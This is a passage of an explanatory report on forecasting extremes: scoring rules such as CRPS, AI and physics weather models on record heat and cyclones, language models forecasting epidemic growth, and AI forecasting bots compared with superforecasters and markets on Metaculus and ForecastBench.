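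These numbers describe PlaSim's climate, which the team held constant. Lancelin and colleagues say they did not examine how well PlaSim's extremes match real ones. Importance sampling finds a simulator's rare events efficiently, but it will still give the wrong probability if the simulator leaves out a cause such as dry soil.

Simulated tests of driverless cars can similarly miss failures that human drivers would not cause. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such a test is far more informative per mile than ordinary driving because it concentrates on deadly situations. But it covers only situations that people got into, so it would miss a car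 stopping on a freeway because of a routing error.

Hakim and Agrawal search for gray swans directly. They took the weather before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022, and searched for small changes that would turn Fiona into a storm like Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. Because the weather model they used is differentiable, they could calculate how each change in the starting conditions would affect the final storm and refine the changes over 1,000 rounds. The resulting storm turned west as Sandy had, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940, which indicates a stronger storm. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, but finer versions also produced a storm stronger than Sandy.

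An emergency planner can use such a storm to check whether sea walls and evacuation routes would cope. But its probability is unknown, because the method searched directly for the worst outcome it could find. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures, none produced anything close to that storm. By the rule of three, the chance that such a random change would produce one is below about 0.3%, so it could still be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

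## How learned models forecast record weather and growth that breaks

A city preparing for a heatwave needs to know how hot it will get, and a hospital preparing for an epidemic needs to know how many patients will come. In 2026, several research teams tested learned predictors on quantities like these, for which past cases may be a poor guide. The tests covered weather beyond all local records and numbers that grow faster and faster until the growth stops. In both areas, how the forecasters ranked depended heavily on the scoring method.

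### Scoring a forecast of an amount

A weather ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in some other random way. Suppose an ensemble of three members forecasts highs of 38, 40 and 42 °C for a town, and the actual high is 41 °C. The ensemble gives a probability for every question of the form "will the high be at most $z$?". For 39 °C the probability is one in three, and for 41 °C it is two in three. Each of these yes-or-no questions has a Brier score, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

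$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the high is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the actual high $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For the town, the sum has three parts:

| Thresholds | Forecast probability | Outcome | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 40 °C | 1/3 | 0 | 0.111 | 2 °C | 0.222 |
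| 40 to 41 °C | 2/3 | 0 | 0.444 | 1 °C | 0.444 |
| 41 to 42 °C | 2/3 | 1 | 0.111 | 1 °C | 0.111 |

The CRPS is 0.78 °C, and lower is better. Thresholds below 38 °C and above 42 °C add nothing, because all three members were on the same side of them as the observed temperature. If all three members had forecast 40 °C, the CRPS would have been 1 °C, the size of the error. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule because the Brier score is proper at every threshold.

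An analyst who cares about extremes can use the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up only the thresholds above a level fixed in advance, such as the town's old record. With the old record at 40 °C, the forecast scores 0.56. If the high had been 38 °C, it would still have scored $(1/3)^2 \times 2 = 0.22$, because the member at 42 °C put a third of the probability on a record that did not happen.

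### The forecaster's dilemma

After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate how the public judges forecasters mostly after a disaster. If forecasts are judged only when a disaster happens, a forecaster does best by always predicting one.

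They demonstrate the problem with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with a variance of 1/3 and an unpredictable part with a variance of 2/3. The ideal forecaster reports the predictable part, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to it:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average every time | 0.99 | 4.30 |
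| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extremes. Very high outcomes mostly occur when the unpredictable part happens to be high, so even the ideal forecast, which no honest forecaster could improve on, tends to be too low for them. It averages 1 when the outcome is 3 and 2 when the outcome is 6, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 2 to 4.

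*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same incentive in retail, where managers ask about the forecast only after the strawberries have sold out by midday. Analysts can avoid the dilemma by fixing a threshold in advance and scoring every case, including those where nothing extreme happened.

### AI weather models against the record book

Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from decades of weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics model. By 2023, AI models matched or beat the leading physics models on average scores.

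In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues asked whether this success extends to weather outside the training data, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Against these values, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set in 2020. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so these are not separate events.

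Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at nearly every lead time. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data.

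Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred can also produce growing errors, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared how well the models separated records from other days, counting false alarms as well as misses, and HRES still did better. HRES also did better in cases where both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record.

All three AI models forecast a single number for each place and time. Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same data. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported in June that the team was testing whether they do.

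### Why training on squared error mutes extremes

A model that learns by minimising squared error has a reason to avoid extreme forecasts even if it knows that an extreme is possible:

1. Today's measurements leave several futures open. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of 36 °C in five days and a 20% chance of 42 °C. Its record is 40 °C.
2. The model must give one number $x$, and training penalises the squared gap between $x$ and the actual temperature $Y$.
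3. The expected penalty is $\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2 + \text{Var}(Y)$. The model controls only the first term, which is zero when $x$ is the mean.
4. The mean is $0.8\times36 + 0.2\times42 = 37.2$ °C, with an expected penalty of 5.8. Forecasting 36 °C would cost 7.2, and forecasting 42 °C would cost 28.8.
5. The model therefore says 37.2 °C in every such situation. It never forecasts a record, although one such situation in five produces one.

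A single run of a physics model gives one possible future, in this case 36 or 42 °C. Across many towns, it forecasts about the right number of records, but often in the wrong places. Its average squared error is twice that of a model that forecasts the average of the possible temperatures.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a single physics run, such as HRES, with a forecast of the mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The difference in type explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it explains their larger errors on record days less well. In the example, the mean forecast misses every record by 4.8 °C, a squared error of 23.0, while a randomly chosen physics run has a higher average squared error of 28.8. HRES differs from a random run because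 it has a finer grid than the ensemble and starts from the central estimate of current conditions. Its advantage on record days must come partly from such differences, or from the data used to check the forecasts.

### Probabilistic models on record heat

In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues tested two probabilistic AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They set the record thresholds using data from 1979 to 2017 and scored the forecasts for every day. They also tested the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely publish raw output.

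| System | Brier score on records, improvement over physics ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The Brier scores and the final column are for forecasts made three days ahead, while the missed records are for forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, even those made 12 hours ahead.

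The share of missed records is calculated only from days when a record was set, so a model can lower it by forecasting too many records. The corrected physics ensemble misses as few records as WeatherNext 2 partly because it forecasts about 1.4 times as many as occur. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms, and both AI models score clearly better on it.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year and examined more extreme heat. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's with the threshold at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better with it two local standard deviations higher. If AI models couldn't forecast heat far beyond past extremes, one would expect their advantage to shrink at the higher threshold rather than grow.

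But only 28 heat cases went that far beyond the record, and much of the gain came from days without a new record. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from assigning less probability to records that did not happen. That is useful because it reduces false alarms, but it is different from forecasting actual records better. The evidence for better forecasts of actual records is stronger for cold. On the deepest cold records, WeatherNext 2's average tail score was 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics ensemble.

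### The choice of truth

No dataset gives the exact temperature everywhere, and the usual ones disagree about which temperatures were records. Wessel and colleagues used HRES's own starting conditions as the truth for their main results. That dataset has 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score on records at some lead times. An earlier AI model trained only on ERA5 beat the physics ensemble on ERA5 but did badly on HRES's starting conditions.

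Thermometer readings are a more independent check, though both datasets draw on them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. It still missed about half of the station records, while the physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against its own starting conditions. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either dataset.

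The April finding therefore holds in part. Single-number AI forecasts do understate extremes, so a weather service that warns only when such a forecast passes a threshold will warn too rarely. The weakness on strong winds also has some support. The 2022 ensembles had mixed results on them too, and one of the four was worse than the physics ensemble at every lead time. The broader claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond past extremes does not hold for local heat records.

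Neither October study proves that AI models can extrapolate to weather unlike anything in their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a record in one place may resemble conditions in the training data from elsewhere. Heat that would break records in London, for example, is ordinary in Seville. Both studies also cover only one year.

### Tropical cyclones

The strongest cyclones are a harder test, because few places on Earth have had comparable storms. In 2025 Sun and colleagues asked whether AI weather models can forecast "gray swan" cyclones, which are stronger than any in their training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study found that AI models underpredict the intensity of the most extreme storms, and that FourCastNet does much better when its training data include such storms. This is more direct evidence of an extrapolation problem than errors on local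 records, because the experiment changed the training data.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic models on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength. They converted each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability density and measured the density at the storm's actual position. On 41 storms from 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics ensemble about 90% of the time. Its log score was better by 0.93 on average, which means it typically gave the actual position about 2.5 times the density ($e^{0.93}$). On 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, the AI models GenCast and FourCastNet 3 beat the physics ensemble only 68% and 58% of the time, respectively.

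FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds more accurately than the physics ensemble did, but forecast them too weak. The physics ensemble's peak winds were within 10% of the reference on average. The AI models did reproduce how wind strengthens as pressure falls, so the storms they forecast were realistic in structure but too mild.

These tests started from storms known to have formed, so they don't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms. Physics-based models have done better in other tests. Chalumeau and colleagues cite TCBench, a 2026 benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles.

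Pangu-Weather's accuracy also varied with the kind of track a storm took. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 104 cyclones in the Northwest Pacific. Compared with ECMWF's physics model, Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller on ordinary tracks, 9.4% larger on 14 tracks with sudden turns, and 33% smaller on seven tracks that looped. Rarity alone does not explain the larger errors on sudden turns, because loops were even rarer. The sudden-turn and loop groups are both small, and the researchers sorted the storms by the tracks they eventually took.

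### Language models and growth that breaks

An epidemic grows faster and faster until immunity or a public-health measure stops it. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models were worse at forecasting series that follow this pattern. They gave the models past values without saying what the numbers measured. The models forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the future value, and the team scored these forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

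The team then ranked close to 30 models by general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better, and a negative one that they forecast worse:

| Data, at long horizons | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
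| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 (not significant) |

In the simulated epidemics, the models were given 60 days of rising cases and forecast up to 210 days ahead. An intervention later cut transmission, and cases fell. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which made their 90th-percentile forecasts far higher but barely changed their 10th-percentile forecasts. The linear control series also had a drop, but extending a straight line past it produces a far smaller error. More capable models did better on linear series even when the drop was permanent. A break therefore makes more capable models forecast worse only if the growth before it was accelerating.

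Measles is the most useful of the real datasets because the team used all 1,339 suitable combinations of state and season instead of choosing severe ones. Two weeks ahead, the correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was +0.64. It reached zero at about eight weeks and was negative from 12 weeks on. Influenza also rises and falls, but less explosively. The team had specified accelerating growth as the trigger before testing either disease, so the null result for influenza supports the explanation. The support is weak, though, because a second influenza test included only seven models.

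An experiment with four versions of Llama 3.1 separated the effect of model size from that of later training. On simulated epidemics, the smaller instruction-tuned model had a CRPS at least ten times worse than its base model on 41% of series, and the larger one did on 63%. This never happened on linear series.

### Whether naming the domain helps

The capable models may simply have lacked context, since unlabelled numbers give a forecaster little reason to expect a break. Merrill and colleagues tested this by identifying the data. For COVID-19, naming the country and starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation also became positive for house prices and less negative for measles and the simulated epidemics, but it did not change for hyperinflation.

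The models had the relevant knowledge. When asked directly what had been happening in each country, four of them identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. It still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

### Why yes-or-no scores hid the problem

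Suppose an epidemic turns out to have 500 cases in the forecast week. Forecaster A had given a 70% chance of 500 cases and a 30% chance of 2,000. Forecaster B had given an 80% chance of 500 and a 20% chance of 100,000.

| Forecaster | Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 135 cases |
| B | 0.04 | 3,980 cases |

B scores better on the yes-or-no question because 20% is closer to zero than 30%. That question doesn't change if the bad case means 100,000 patients instead of 2,000, but the CRPS includes all the thresholds in between.

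Merrill and colleagues found this reversal when they had models forecast the future of simulated civilisations in a strategy game, including their wealth and territory. For quantities that could collapse, more capable models tended to forecast worse as measured by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51 between capability and forecast quality. When the team turned the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, the correlation was +0.50.

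The claim that capable models are worse forecasters calls for caution, partly because growth broke in every simulated epidemic and the team picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had broken in them. This selection favours whoever expects growth to stop, which is a version of the forecaster's dilemma. The team did not test accelerating growth that continued. In the strategy game, the correlation was strongest for wealth (−0.46), which fell sharply in 91% of the games, and weak for population (−0.12) and number of cities (−0.10), which fell in fewer than half.

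The other reason is that a few absurd forecasts can dominate an average CRPS. When forecasting measles 16 weeks ahead, some of the best models had average scores of around 400 cases, while several others had scores above 100,000. Yet the models' 90th-percentile forecasts were usually too low. Only 21% of outcomes fell below them, although more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. The more capable models were therefore better calibrated in the upper tail, but their mistakes there added more to their average CRPS.

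### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no forecasts

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that skill at yes-or-no questions can be a poor guide to skill at forecasts where the size of the outcome matters. The difference between the two kinds of forecast is small for quantities with thin tails, such as those that follow a bell curve, and can be large for those with fat tails, where rare events account for much of the total. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes the same point, that the size of a payoff can matter far more than its probability.

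Suppose, for example, that losses follow a power law, so that once a loss exceeds £1 million, the chance that it exceeds £$x$ million is $x^{-\alpha}$. The average amount above the first million is then £$1/(\alpha-1)$ million, which is £0.5 million for $\alpha = 3$ and £6.7 million for $\alpha = 1.15$. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of passing £1 million gets the same Brier score in both cases, even without knowing $\alpha$. In extreme value theory, $1/\alpha$ is the shape parameter of the tail, which is very hard to estimate from few records.

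Record heat gives the objection little support. Taleb's own distinction would suggest this, since temperatures don't exceed records by factors of ten. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble by 24% when Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts only on whether a record was broken, and by 22% to 24% when they also scored how hot it got. Cyclones are closer to his concern, because a model can correctly predict where a storm will strike and still underestimate its winds.

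The results on accelerating growth strongly support him, because the same forecasts received opposite rankings. This matters for benchmarks that score language models on yes-or-no questions, such as ForecastBench. But the problem is the choice of thresholds more than the yes-or-no form, since the CRPS is itself a sum of yes-or-no scores. For measles, Merrill and colleagues tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The losses therefore came mainly from thresholds above that range, which a benchmark could include by asking about 10,000 or 100,000 cases as well as 1,000.

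The CRPS also differs from a real payoff. It penalizes forecasting 1,000 patients too many as much as forecasting 1,000 too few, but a hospital may find a shortage of beds much worse than a surplus. Such a hospital might prefer a model with a high upper tail, as long as the tail isn't too high to plan for.

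## Track records: how AI forecasts of world events compare with people and markets

ForecastBench is one of several public contests that test AI systems and people on questions about world events. A typical question is whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. A forecaster's track record is its scores on such questions once the answers are known. In the second quarter of 2025, professional human forecasters had a clearly better record than the best AI systems. By the end of summer 2026, their records on questions that settle within a few months were too close to tell which was better.

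### How a language-model forecaster works

An AI forecaster of world events is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through research. A typical program has five steps:

1. Break the question into smaller ones. For the stock market listing, these might be how long such filings usually take and whether the company has hired banks.
2. Search for news and data on each part, and discard pages that are out of date or irrelevant.
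3. Ask one or more models for a forecast several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.
4. Combine the forecasts, often by taking the median.
5. Correct the result for known habits. If a bot has been overconfident, its developer can fit Platt scaling to its past forecasts or stop it from going above, say, 98%.

Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and bots, enters dozens of simple bots of its own. These generally run one search, forecast five times and combine the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus tells them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, and says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

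More elaborate systems use several models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the system of Cassi AI, one of the strongest entrants. In this system, several models make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning before giving the final number.

Developers can train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. They give it only information from before the outcome, ask for a probability and reward it according to a proper scoring rule. They can also wipe the model's memory and run it on the same question again, which they can't do with a person (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026).

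It is not clear which of these steps matter most. Metaculus surveyed bot makers in spring 2026 and tested 33 features of their bots, but none was significantly linked to performance after correcting for the number of tests. More reasoning did help, since the bot that reasoned for longer won in all eight pairs of otherwise identical bots. The research program around the model also seems to matter more than it used to. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

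AI's main advantage over people is probably speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. It also reports that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has compared teams of bots and professional forecasters in six seasons. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring 2026 season. It worked like this:

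1. Bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records on the platform, answered a random 99 of them.
2. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.
3. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the *other* questions, so that luck on the 99 shared questions could not get a bot onto the team.
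4. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two results.

If the bot team gave probability $b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{b}{h}.$$

This is the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, times 100. Zero is a tie, and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for every season so far:

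| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 0.3% less. The gap narrowed faster than Metaculus had expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, but it based this on single models with a standard prompt, which are weaker than a team of the best bots.

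In summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Most bots were much worse than the ten on the bot team, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The spring comparison favoured the bots in one way. The platform rejects a numeric forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so a bot's very worst numeric errors don't lower its score. Such errors can dominate an average score, as the forecasts of accelerating growth showed.

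### How much a hundred questions can show

The summer result does not prove that the teams are equally good. A p-value of 0.935 means that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.26 points or more 93.5% of the time. On a bell curve, that corresponds to a gap of 0.082 standard errors. The standard error is therefore

$$\frac{0.26}{0.082} \approx 3.2 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to +6.0. This fits the other p-value that Wilson reports, 0.784 for the change since spring, since a standard error of 3.2 would give about 0.79.

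The summer tie is therefore measured less precisely than the spring one, although its average is closer to zero. The interval is still narrow enough to be useful. If the professionals typically gave 60% to what happened, the bots typically gave it between 56% and 64%. A gap like the one in 2025 would lie far outside that range.

Finding a small real difference takes many more questions. If the score varies from question to question with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real edge of $\delta$ points is approximately

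$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The spring interval implies that $\sigma$ was about 18 points. If the summer season also had about 100 shared questions, its $\sigma$ was about 32.

| Real edge per question | Questions needed, spring spread | Questions needed, summer spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 320 |
| 2 points | 650 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| 0.26 points | 38,000 | 118,000 |

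With 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, establishing a one-point edge would take almost nine years even with the smaller spread, and the bots would have changed many times by then. But a one-point edge would rarely matter to people who use the forecasts, since it is the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 60% and 60.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Forecasts on ten questions about the same war or central bank can all go wrong together, so those questions provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight when it ranks the bots, but it gives equal weight to all the questions that both bots and professionals answered.

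### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who built the winner alone, estimates that building it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

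The Cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than the comparison with the professionals, because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Its scoring also rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for longer, which favours those who answer every question early and keep their answers up to date. This is easier for a bot than for a person with limited time.

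*Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, but the September Cup win was one of several strong results. Preseen's system had come third in the spring Cup, and Liang's bot was also leading a separate Metaculus contest, open only to AI systems, when it won in September.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Superforecasters are people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached their level. The benchmark has two kinds of question:

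- Dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.
- Market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

Dataset questions and market questions count equally in the overall score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI system first matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above them on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

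The institute calls this parity because it could not rule out that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. As with the Metaculus tie, these p-values don't prove equality. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

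The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters made a single set, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post based on the benchmark's public data and code. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published the results by early December.

### How the benchmark compares different questions

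The AI systems in the July ranking and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. To adjust for this, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecast's score. For market questions, that estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

According to Dominus, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had been settled by August 2026. Subtracting the market's score of 0.1003 gives an adjusted score of −0.0173, where lower is better. Cassi's adjusted score, on a separate set of later questions, is −0.0220. Cassi is ahead by 0.0047, but the two published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

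The leaderboard turns these scores into a number from 0 to 100, the Brier Index. If $a$ is the adjusted score and $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions, then the index is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{a+C}\right).$$

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, which raised $C$. Their forecasts had not changed. Comparing an AI system's August index with their April index would therefore make the AI look worse than it was.

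### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, is a prominent critic of the claim that AI matches human forecasters. Its commercial interest is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but several are sound.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI systems with people who forecast once, two years earlier. They worked largely alone, while superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals. The new round could resolve the objection that the human forecasts are old, but not the one about teamwork unless the institute also changed the format.

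Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that the comparison is unfair to a single model. The human score is the median of a whole group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The comparison is less unfair to a system such as Cassi's, which combines several models.

Metaculus's comparison avoids both problems. Its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same week, could talk to each other, and combined their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited these professionals' large lead over AI to support its position. The professionals no longer held that lead in the spring results, published in September.

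Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports some superforecasters' worry that, when scores on different sets of questions are compared, each layer of statistical adjustment adds uncertainty. For example, forecasters find it easier to beat the market when its forecast is uncertain, so a set with many such questions could make whoever answered it look more skilled than they are. Dominus tested this by reweighting the questions that the superforecasters answered to match the whole pool. Their adjusted score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

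That check doesn't show whether the market itself has changed. If AI traders have made prices more accurate since 2024, beating the price by a given amount is harder now, so the adjustment understates the skill of today's systems. If prices have become less accurate, the adjustment overstates that skill.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgement about unusual events. The institute's examples include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A forecaster with a database can make fairly good forecasts on both.

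### The market-price test

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, so a good score could just reflect an accurate price. The price is from the day the question set was built, ten days before forecasts were due. The superforecasters also saw it, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored worse than the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. This does not quite match the post's best-known result, which is that the 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown and that no entry clearly beat it. On questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so someone who copied the older price exactly would also have scored worse than the newer one, by 0.0076 on average.

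A separate count in the post uses the price that forecasters saw. Copying that price would give a Brier Index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (about three quarters) scored no higher. The count doesn't test whether the differences are due to chance, and some entries close to 70.9 could land on the other side of it with different questions.

The post's account of the scoring agrees with Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* where they overlap, including that the two kinds of question have equal weight. The post's formula also correctly gives an index of 50 to someone who always forecasts 50%. The choice of the newer price rests on the post's reading of the code and on an explanation it attributes to the institute, that the newer price is the right comparison because entrants have tools. This stricter comparison is reasonable for entrants with web access,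 since they could have looked up the current price.

Simple models get most of their forecasting skill from the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the price, and Dominus reports median index values of 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Without the price, the models barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, and even with it they do worse than they would by repeating it.

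It is harder to show that the best systems copy market prices. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. But half the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so even a forecaster who never saw the price would agree with it most of the time. A high correlation is a reason to suspect copying, but only a test without the price could confirm it.

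Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve decides on rates only about eight times a year, so a test that began in November 2024 covers too few decisions to show much.

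### The best of many entrants

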